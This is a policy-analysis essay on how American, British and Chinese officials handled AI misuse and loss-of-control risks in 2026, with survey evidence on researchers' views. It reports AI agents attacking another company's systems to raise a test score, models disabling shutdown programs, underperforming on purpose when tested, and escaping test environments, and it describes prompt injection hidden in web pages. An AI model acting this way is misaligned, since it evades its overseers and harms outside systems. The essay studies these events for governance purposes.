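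| Judea Pearl | Anthropic is not a safe company | Unclear | A company's conduct |

None of them based these positions on Searle's kind of understanding. By 2026 they were mostly arguing about questions that a test or an investigation could settle.

### Washington: hacking by people, then hacking by agents

The first American document of the year was a June executive order that grew out of an argument about cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos and similar models had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to strengthen the country's defenses. Trump had planned to sign a version in May but postponed the ceremony because he worried that the order could weaken America's technological lead, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites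 vetting of top AI models*. Senior aides then persuaded him that the government could not delay a framework indefinitely. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the main change was to cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

Trump signed it on June 2. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process with three steps:

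1. Agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting others, how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, and help it to choose those partners.

Developers do not have to take part, and the order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory license. Federal agencies got firmer instructions, including 30-day deadlines to improve their cyber defenses and to form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

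The order addresses only misuse, not models that break into computers without anyone wanting them to. A classified hacking test would probably identify many of the models capable of such unrequested break-ins, because they require the same skill as misuse. But the test measures what a model can do on request, not whether it will do things nobody requested, as the agents did in July.

The order also gave scientists outside government little to examine. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump that the framework for reviewing models "must be public", in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group led by Brad Carson.

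#### The accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

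The first layer covers both kinds of risk. Companies are to watch for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, which are mainly dangers of misuse. They are also to monitor alignment, meaning whether a model pursues its developers' intended aims, and to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This last clause closely matches the July incident and probably would not have been written a year earlier.

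Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law requires the companies to follow it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the accord, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while David Sacks, who had not signed it but advised Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A year earlier, Sacks had rated AI models' ability to set their own objectives at zero. But agents that decide to attack another company to improve a test score are at least setting their own subgoals.

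On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Nick Bostrom had used the term for machines far beyond human ability, but the order applied it to all AI, including spam filters. The new term changed no safety requirement. Officials can describe AI in grand terms and still leave companies to supervise themselves, so the words a government uses for AI are poor evidence of which risks it takes seriously.

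#### The December deadlines

The accord set no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the White House published some on December 3, after its AI task force met with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

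The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Each company also chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, as in ordinary accounting, where auditors have sometimes been reluctant to upset a client. A good auditor could still find serious problems, as the METR and Redwood researchers did at OpenAI in six days. Whether the public learns about those problems will depend partly on who controls the redactions.

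Scientists had no obvious place in this arrangement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who came from business, investment and law. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, attended the December meeting, but his background is in investment and government.

The June order and the accord also left out CAISI. The order gave the leading role to the NSA and the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, and listed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, only among those they had to consult. The accord's four layers consist of company staff, hired auditors and board members. Neither document added loss of control to the tasks that Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025, which center on hacking, weapons and foreign models.

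### London: a letter, a speech and a compact

Britain's AI Security Institute had a much bigger part in what its government did. On November 30 Burnham read out parts of a letter he had received from the institute the day before to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne (2026) printed these passages in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

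The institute also warned that present safety methods had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors made these claims about ability and the state of the science without needing to tell the prime minister that machines understand anything. They also stated their uncertainty without treating "very unlikely" as "impossible", and still told him what they thought he should worry about.

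Burnham told the committee that the world needed to draw a line. He proposed four principles, which the government hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
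- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first principle is about control, and part of the last is about misuse. The other two would help with both. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He warned of recursive self-improvement by name, calling it a "dangerous tipping point".

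He may find agreement difficult. In September the G20 had produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which has a confusingly similar title but a very different emphasis. It opens with productivity, competitiveness and the revival of factories.

#### Who advised him

Burnham said his intervention was prompted by the AI Security Institute, conversations with other leaders and the companies, where some people had told him that even they were worried and that governments needed to step in. The Prime Minister's Office records that he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on the Saturday before the hearing, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

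Hassabis is an elite scientist as well as an executive, having shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. Amodei, a former researcher, was the first author of the 2016 paper on cleaning robots that the Obama White House quoted. Both men have a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. It is unclear whether warning about their own products serves that interest, though a skeptic would say that rules tend to protect the leading companies. The government's announcement named no university scientist, unlike in 2023, when Bengio's appointment was front-page news for the taskforce.

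The directors' letter probably put in writing what the institute had already been telling Burnham, rather than suddenly changing his mind, and he probably asked them to publish it so that others could see his reasons. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda, and he told the committee that he had taken considerable advice before speaking.

Members of Parliament had also been pressing Burnham. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, Business Quarter reported, and Liam Byrne's committee published its own report on AI safety in mid-November. Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed many of those in the report. He also raised Anthropic's redactions and asked whether the companies would accept such principles. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the companies directly, including Anthropic. He indicated that international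 principles should come before a British law.

#### What the institute does now

The government has given the institute the job of publishing details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami and offering its expertise to other countries. The institute will also continue to evaluate companies' models, which still depends on the companies' cooperation. The latest budget put £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, in addition to £200 million from an earlier spending review. Most of these items are about defending people from attackers, and the government did not say how much of the money was for control research.

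A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before had made that easy to justify. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He told the committee that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

### Did officials respond to scientists or to events?

The two American documents allow a rough before-and-after comparison, since the same president signed one five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and the other eleven weeks after it. The June order covered only misuse, while the September accord also covered models that act in ways their developers did not intend. None of the scientists discussed above announced a new view of machine understanding in between, and the new clause describes an event rather than anyone's theory. In this case, officials were almost certainly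 reacting to what had happened.

They were also reacting to voters, with congressional elections five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI down. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. Public alarm can explain the accord, and the industry's influence may help explain why it was voluntary.

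Researchers still had to explain the events. Without the investigators from METR and Redwood, the public would have known that a company's agents had attacked another company, but not that 1,200 of them had been in contact or what they seemed to be after. Researchers influenced the response by measuring and explaining, whereas in the hypothesis they do so when a famous scientist's opinion about the nature of AI reaches a minister.

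In Britain, ministers founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, while Hinton and Bengio were warning about loss of control. Three years later, its successor told Burnham, a prime minister from another party, that AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it. Burnham gave Rishi Sunak credit for that. The scientists' beliefs in 2023 therefore probably influenced policy in 2026, through an institution that kept collecting evidence after press coverage declined. The United States had no institution of equal standing, and its officials addressed loss of control only after an incident forced them to.

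| Measure | Misuse | Control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Hacking tests, stronger cyber defenses, prosecution of people who hack with AI | Nothing | Binds federal agencies; voluntary for companies |
| US accord, September 2026, and December deadlines | Monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical threats | Monitoring of alignment; preventing unintended hacking | Voluntary |
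| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Security rules, reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, fines | Nothing | Binding once Parliament passes it |
| Manchester Compact | Keeping AI from bad actors | Human control and the ability to intervene | Proposed |

In both countries the firm commitments are about attackers, while those about control are promises or proposals. China had a similar division by 2025, with binding rules on content and mostly non-binding texts on loss of control. Disbelief in machine understanding does not explain the division well in Britain, where the prime minister had just made human control his central principle. A more practical explanation is that officials know how to write a cybersecurity law. They can require an electricity company to report an attack within 24 hours and fine it if it does not. Nobody has yet devised a test that would prove a powerful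 model will stay under control, so officials have no equivalent standard to enforce.

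## 2026 in China: loss of control enters the leader's speeches and the rules

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping as saying in July that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" of AI. Two months later, TC260 published its third safety framework. Its drafters described models that had refused to shut down, but one page earlier they had written that machines still needed a breakthrough in theory and technology before they could understand the world on their own. Chinese officials thus gave loss of control much more attention in 2026 without first deciding that AI understands anything.

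### A new benchmark, an agent craze and talks with Washington

Xi had already spoken of "loss of control" in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on his July speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech was his first known use of the phrase for AI specifically. Outsiders know little about what prompted the January remark, but it came half a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident cannot have started the change.

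On February 10 CAICT released the second version of its safety benchmark. The first had covered content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. The second added tests for AI agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance. It also added a category called frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT introduced this category even though it had ranked loss of control a medium-low priority less than three months earlier and had repeated in January that language models lack true understanding.

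CAICT's first results for the year covered agents that run on users' devices, according to AI Safety in China. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and it was unclear when it would test the rest.

Meanwhile, OpenClaw had made AI agents a national concern. The program, which can run commands and use files on its owner's computer, spread rapidly in China early in the year. The industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database on February 5. In March the national computer emergency center described how instructions hidden in a web page could make it leak data, and said it might also misinterpret what its user wanted. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that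 OpenClaw could spread misinformation. This was a concern about content, even though the program's main novelty was that it could take actions.

In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must get better at discovering and blocking improper behavior, intervening when it happens and recovering from it, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data and software flaws. The phrase would cover failures much less serious than an AI system that nobody can stop, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

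AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report on agents that took a similar approach. The report dealt mostly with data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. TC260 proposed eight new standards and wanted six of them within two years. Many of these precautions would be useful whether an agent misbehaves because of a hacker, a bug or a goal of its own, so officials could adopt them without deciding which danger was greatest.

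The same month, Xi and President Donald Trump met in Beijing and agreed to open government talks on AI. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* connects the renewed interest to Anthropic's Mythos model. Some Chinese experts worried about loss of control as well as the model's hacking ability. In an article that AI Safety in China summarizes, they cited Yoshua Bengio's international report, warned that losing control of AI could lead to nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead a response.

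These experts were probably not typical. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, people in Chinese policy and industry still focused mainly on American chip restrictions, model registration, content compliance and copyright. Some asked why the United States, which had no federal AI law, should lead a conversation about safety.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold the next meeting by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither agreed to slow anything down. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on the results.

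### What Xi meant by losing control

In July, Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never before attended in person. Near the beginning he asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" The question is weak evidence that he believes machines think. Arcesati connects it with the party's long-standing vision of people and machines working together to raise economic growth. Xi called for new laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, and said AI should always remain under human control.

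Arcesati thinks "loss of control" here probably means AI systems misbehaving, but she doubts that the leadership shares the international safety community's concern about misaligned goals. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks is one clue that it might, since inherent risks come from the technology itself. TC260's framework uses the same terms. It lists deception and refusal to obey users as inherent risks, and a possible escape from human control as a secondary risk, along with effects on jobs and ethics. If Xi was using the terms in this sense, together they cover both the early signs of loss of control and the final outcome. But they also cover biased training data and unemployment, so we can't tell from them which danger he had in mind.

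"Control" may also have meant something broader. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that treated preserving people's own judgment and power in an age of AI as part of human control. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) asks "whose control?" She argues that Chinese officials mostly debate control against speed, while Americans debate safety against speed. The officials' immediate worry is that AI will weaken the party's command of information and social order. Yet the government also aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

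Other specialists focus on the speech's intended audience. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new Shanghai-based body, as a bid to compete with the United States over the rules for AI and to draw developing countries toward Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina makes a similar point about the government documents that accompanied the speech, which included a CAC proposal on the global governance of agents with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". China gives up little by talking about human control, and doing so makes it look responsible to countries without leading AI companies.

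A wish to impress foreigners cannot fully explain the speech, because Xi had already raised the subject in January at a meeting of Chinese leaders. Schaefer also expects the speech to have consequences at home, including more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. China's new export controls on AI, introduced by October, are harder to interpret. Arcesati had noted in July that officials who discussed restricting foreign access to Chinese models might fear either misaligned AI or the loss of valuable technology. The three interpretations are compatible, because Xi could have had all of these concerns when he gave the speech.

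### The September warnings and Framework 3.0

The texts that officials published in September were much more specific. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk for reporters, according to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The second was a leap in what models can do. She warned that the risk of "extreme loss of control" was appearing, citing agents that had recently escaped from test environments and attacked real systems. She said risk was shifting from "generating harmful content" to "acting autonomously". The fifth was "technological hegemony", by which she meant export controls and unfair test reports that some countries used against others.

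TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. In 2025 the drafters had imagined a future leap in intelligence, but in the new preface they wrote that AI was already showing a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. I. J. Good had described this scenario in 1965. The drafters thought people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process might exceed human prediction and control.

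The drafters also described behavior that researchers had already observed. Some models had changed or disabled the program that was supposed to shut them down. Others had deliberately performed badly when they recognized a test, or had broken into outside systems to get better scores. TC260 classified this behavior as a defect of the models and added a separate entry for agents that begin a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. That entry is close to Stephen Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and it explains the danger better than CAICT did in 2025, when it linked loss of control to self-awareness.

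In the same list, the drafters blamed AI's false statements on its limited data and statistical methods, and on the lack of a breakthrough in machine understanding. They saw no contradiction between this doubt about machine understanding and their warning, a few paragraphs later, that models might deceive their testers.

The drafters kept some older priorities. They called promoting innovation the first task and wanted regulators to use "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products and make mistakes under supervision. But they also called for research on internationally agreed rules for catastrophic risks. A separate appendix on managing agents takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text.

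Experts had a large part in the drafting, under the CAC's supervision. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology center, along with unnamed research institutes and companies. This makes it hard to trace any passage to a particular scientist.

The framework is non-binding guidance, but regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Companies therefore have a reason to follow it before they are required to. The CAC has enforced content standards this way since 2024, but those had clear pass marks, and nobody has a comparable measure for loss of control.

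#### "Fearmongering"

On the day TC260 published its warning about self-accelerating AI, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rebuked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a similar warning. Amodei had called for slower development of the most advanced models. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) notes that he had also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. Lee reports that the ministry dismissed his idea as "fearmongering". State media called it a Cold War tactic.

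The next day a reporter asked Guo to elaborate. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, he answered that the faster AI advanced, the sooner people had to improve their measures against loss of control. He cited the new framework and said that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone. The ministry evidently objected to the proposed remedy and to who was proposing it. A slowdown would be especially unattractive to a country still trying to catch up. Trump also opposed one, saying before his September meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

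### Content rules stayed in place

In 2026, Chinese officials wrote specific warnings about the behavior of models, and censorship became no less important to them as their concern about loss of control grew. This suggests that the new concern did not replace censorship and was not only a cover for it.

| Text | Content | Control |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT's benchmark, February | Kept from the first version | New tests for deception and loss of control |
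| Wang's briefing, September 1 | Illegal and harmful information is part of the fourth risk | "Extreme loss of control" is part of the second |
| Chen Yixin's essay, September 13 | Fake media and "public-opinion warfare" come first | Stronger party leadership is part of the remedy |
| Framework 3.0, September 14 | Illegal output is a risk of bad training data and of attacks on models | Deception, refusal to shut down and self-acceleration |

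Chen, the minister of state security, published his essay in a magazine connected with the CAC. According to Lee, he began with political security and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) adds that he saw a danger to "ideological security". He also thought American models such as Mythos could expose vital Chinese systems to attack. These priorities fit his job, which is to protect the party and the state, but he has far more power than the scientists who worry about misaligned AI.

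Some of the rules on AI's interactions with users became stricter. China banned AI partners for minors, and in April TC260 named the safety of humanlike chatbots as one of its six priorities for the year. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026) reports that officials who presented Framework 3.0 on state television still listed identifying AI-generated content and tracing its origin among the main tools of regulation. Lee thinks a Chinese developer's most pressing concern is usually breaking the rules, especially on political content, because a violation can endanger its business immediately. The content rules remained in place alongside the new concern about control.

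### What the scientists said

Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory gained the most direct influence. On March 20 TC260 created a working group on AI safety and made him its chair. His four deputies came from the national computer emergency center, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state center for testing information security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Yet TC260's 2026 priorities, published a few days later, were more practical. They included risk grades for applications, agent safety, guardrails and personal data, but not loss of control by name. Paul Christiano had been in a similar position at the US AI Safety Institute, whose first draft guidance was about misuse.

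In July, Zhou, Bengio and the policy scholar Xue Lan spoke at a safety forum in Shanghai that Concordia AI organized during the conference. The archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists recursive self-improvement among the forum's subjects. The forum could plausibly have influenced TC260, which wrote about recursive self-improvement two months later, but by then companies and officials in several countries were discussing it too.

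Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who had said that language models cannot truly understand the physical world, became more concerned about existing AI while still doubting that general AI would arrive soon. In a lecture that appeared in March 2026, he put truly autonomous general AI 15 to 20 years away and thought it would require breakthroughs in "physical" and "biological" intelligence. He also said that the threat of people using AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium, that deception by models was becoming more prominent, and that networks of agents could cause unpredictable failures.

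Tsinghua CISS reports that the heads of two leading companies, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), also spoke more openly about general AI and emphasized safety evaluation. Tang didn't have to change his view to do so, because he had already expected larger models to keep improving.

The experts chosen for international work were less associated with concern about extreme risks. In February the United Nations appointed two Chinese members to its 40-person scientific panel on AI: Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Both are known mainly for applying AI, although Wang signed a 2024 declaration urging cooperation on AI risks.

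Concordia AI published its 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* on July 14, days before Xi's speech. Its tests of models may matter more to the argument about evidence. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase could come from different tests, because Concordia had introduced a new version of its testing platform in July. Even so, officials now had measurements from a Beijing organization as well as warnings from foreigners.

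Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also added "extreme safety risks" to their proposed AI law and asked that developers monitor for disasters caused by loss of control. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law called for standards and emergency procedures for such risks. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. A law could give the warnings legal force, which they still lack, but nobody outside the government knows whether it will include them.

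### Distance from the frontier

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, she argues, decision makers treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant, low priority and thought regulating applications was enough. Once Chinese models came close to the best American ones, the same officials had reason to pay attention to model safety.

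Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, expressed the older view when he doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to face such risks. This is the claim that AI is weak today, applied only to Chinese AI, and it implies nothing about whether machines can understand. CAICT's 2025 ranking relied on much the same reasoning.

METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which gives a rough idea of how much difference a lag makes. Suppose the leading model can handle tasks that take a person 27 hours.

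| Months behind the leader | Length of tasks the follower's model can handle |
|---|---|
| 10.8 | 3.4 hours |
| 7.2 | 6.8 hours |
| 3.6 | 13.5 hours |
| 0 | 27 hours |

A country that is 10.8 months behind would have most of a year's warning between a dangerous ability appearing abroad and its own companies reaching it. That warning time shrinks as the country catches up, which is a good reason to start preparing before the gap closes. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese industry still working around shortages of computing power, so the gap could widen again.

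Events in the summer supported Lu's argument and weakened Xu's. At the time of the Shanghai conference, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model powerful enough to alarm American policymakers. In August the model got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese developers could no longer assume that only American models did this.

The timing only partly fits Lu's explanation. TC260 had already listed loss of control as a risk in 2024, when Chinese models were further behind. Progress gave China a second motive, because a country with competitive products gains more from a reputation for safety. Lu says it is not yet clear whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and that so far China places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

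Being behind in AI also protects a country only from its own models. An American AI agent that escapes from a test can attack a Chinese hospital no matter how far behind Chinese developers are, and so can a criminal who uses an American model. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that Chinese policymakers had mostly worried about immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety until the hacking ability of the top models made them reconsider. A small team in California said it had used AI to build a program that could have spread through millions of accounts on WeChat, which much of China uses for messages and payments.

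## Do the beliefs cause the priorities? Surveys, comparisons and rival explanations

If scientists' doubts about machine understanding lead governments to neglect loss of control, we would expect researchers who hold those doubts to worry about it less than their colleagues do, and governments to have set their priorities after hearing the doubts. Surveys of researchers can test the first prediction, and comparing dates in three countries can test the second, though less conclusively.

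### What researchers believe and what they fear

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, two-thirds of them academics. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

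The belief that AI will have no goals, the fourth deflationary claim, belongs to the tool cluster. Field also asked about the third claim, and only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce general AI, but this statement is missing from Field's network of the most strongly related beliefs. In this sample, lack of concern was more clearly associated with doubts about AI's goals than with doubts about present methods. Field did not ask whether machines understand anything.

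Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of safety research. About 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument about why a machine might resist shutdown. Among people who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skeptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments rather than opposed to them.

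But people who already worry have more reason to read about safety, so worry could cause familiarity rather than result from it. Field also gave each respondent a randomly chosen short passage to read, such as one by Stuart Russell or an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. None of the passages changed opinions much, which counts against the unfamiliarity explanation, although five minutes of reading is a weak treatment. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also correlated only modestly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate the risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

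A few safety researchers may be responsible for much of this pattern. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. The safety researchers gave "we can always just turn off our AIs" an average of 1.29 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 among academics.

#### The one survey that asked about both

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing the hypothesis. The survey covered 327 researchers who had recently published at least two papers on language technology, about 5% of those who qualified. About 51% thought that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 36% found it plausible that decisions by AI systems would cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

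Researchers who thought such a model could understand language were more likely to think that recent work was leading toward general AI (a correlation of 0.42). Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between questions on different topics, and the link between understanding and catastrophe is not among them. The weakest on the list is 0.28, so the correlation between understanding and catastrophe can be no stronger than that and may be close to zero. They also looked for opinions that tended to go together, and found belief in understanding alongside enthusiasm for larger models, and fear of catastrophe alongside the opinion that much of the field's research was dubious.

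The answers by gender are even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Fewer women than men thought a text-only model could understand language (37% compared with 58%), yet 46% of women found catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of respondents overall.

This evidence is still indirect, because a respondent might have been thinking of a flawed system that someone had put in charge of weapons rather than one that escapes control. More than half of the sample worked in the United States and only 3% in China, and everyone answered before ChatGPT was released. No survey discussed here measures the link between belief in machine understanding and concern about loss of control in the strict sense.

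#### Chinese opinion

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reported a 2021 survey of 1,032 people in China, fewer than a third of whom worked in AI. About 68% thought strong AI, defined as AI that reaches or exceeds the human level, would threaten human existence, but 77% wanted people to develop it. In the written answers, the most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable.

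The survey included 63 scholars with honors from Chinese scientific societies or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the nearest thing to a sample of elite scientists. About 72% of them saw a threat to human existence, but fewer than 5% expected autonomous AI to reach the human level by 2030. Evidently they took the danger seriously even though they thought it was distant. An obvious weakness of the sample is that Zeng's team recruited people partly through friends on WeChat, and Zeng Yi himself has warned of extinction. People who worked in AI were also less convinced of the threat than outsiders.

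*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) claims that most Chinese experts have negative attitudes toward language models, and cites a survey that the same research center published on the same date. Zeng and Sun did not ask about language models, so their survey cannot support that claim. The skeptics Fu quotes mostly worry about wasted money, duplicated projects and lost jobs. One of them, CAC chief engineer Sun Weimin, said in 2025 that large models were overhyped and still far from being real tools of production. So the regulator had a skeptic in a senior technical job, but his doubts were about the models' usefulness rather than their understanding.

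#### Asking for the biggest worry

Newer surveys better show how researchers rank the dangers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their biggest worry. Only 3% chose existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, breaks down 3,718 answers. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, while 4.0% named alignment and control and 3.4% existential risk. Another 9.9% named "misuse", but Karanam used that category for any incorrect or inappropriate use. Deliberate harm therefore ranked above loss of control, but by less than the 3% figure suggests.

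Field cites an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. The two results are compatible, because a person can think disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something else. Some researchers also disliked how AI Impacts framed its questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey did not say how AI would cause extinction.

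Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate 24 risks in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing one by 2030, and AI that pursues the wrong goals about 17%. The order of the two is uncertain, because the range for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to about 28%. A government that ranks misuse slightly above loss of control therefore agrees with these experts, and its advisers need not hold a deflationary view of machine understanding to reach that ranking.

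### How experts influence officials

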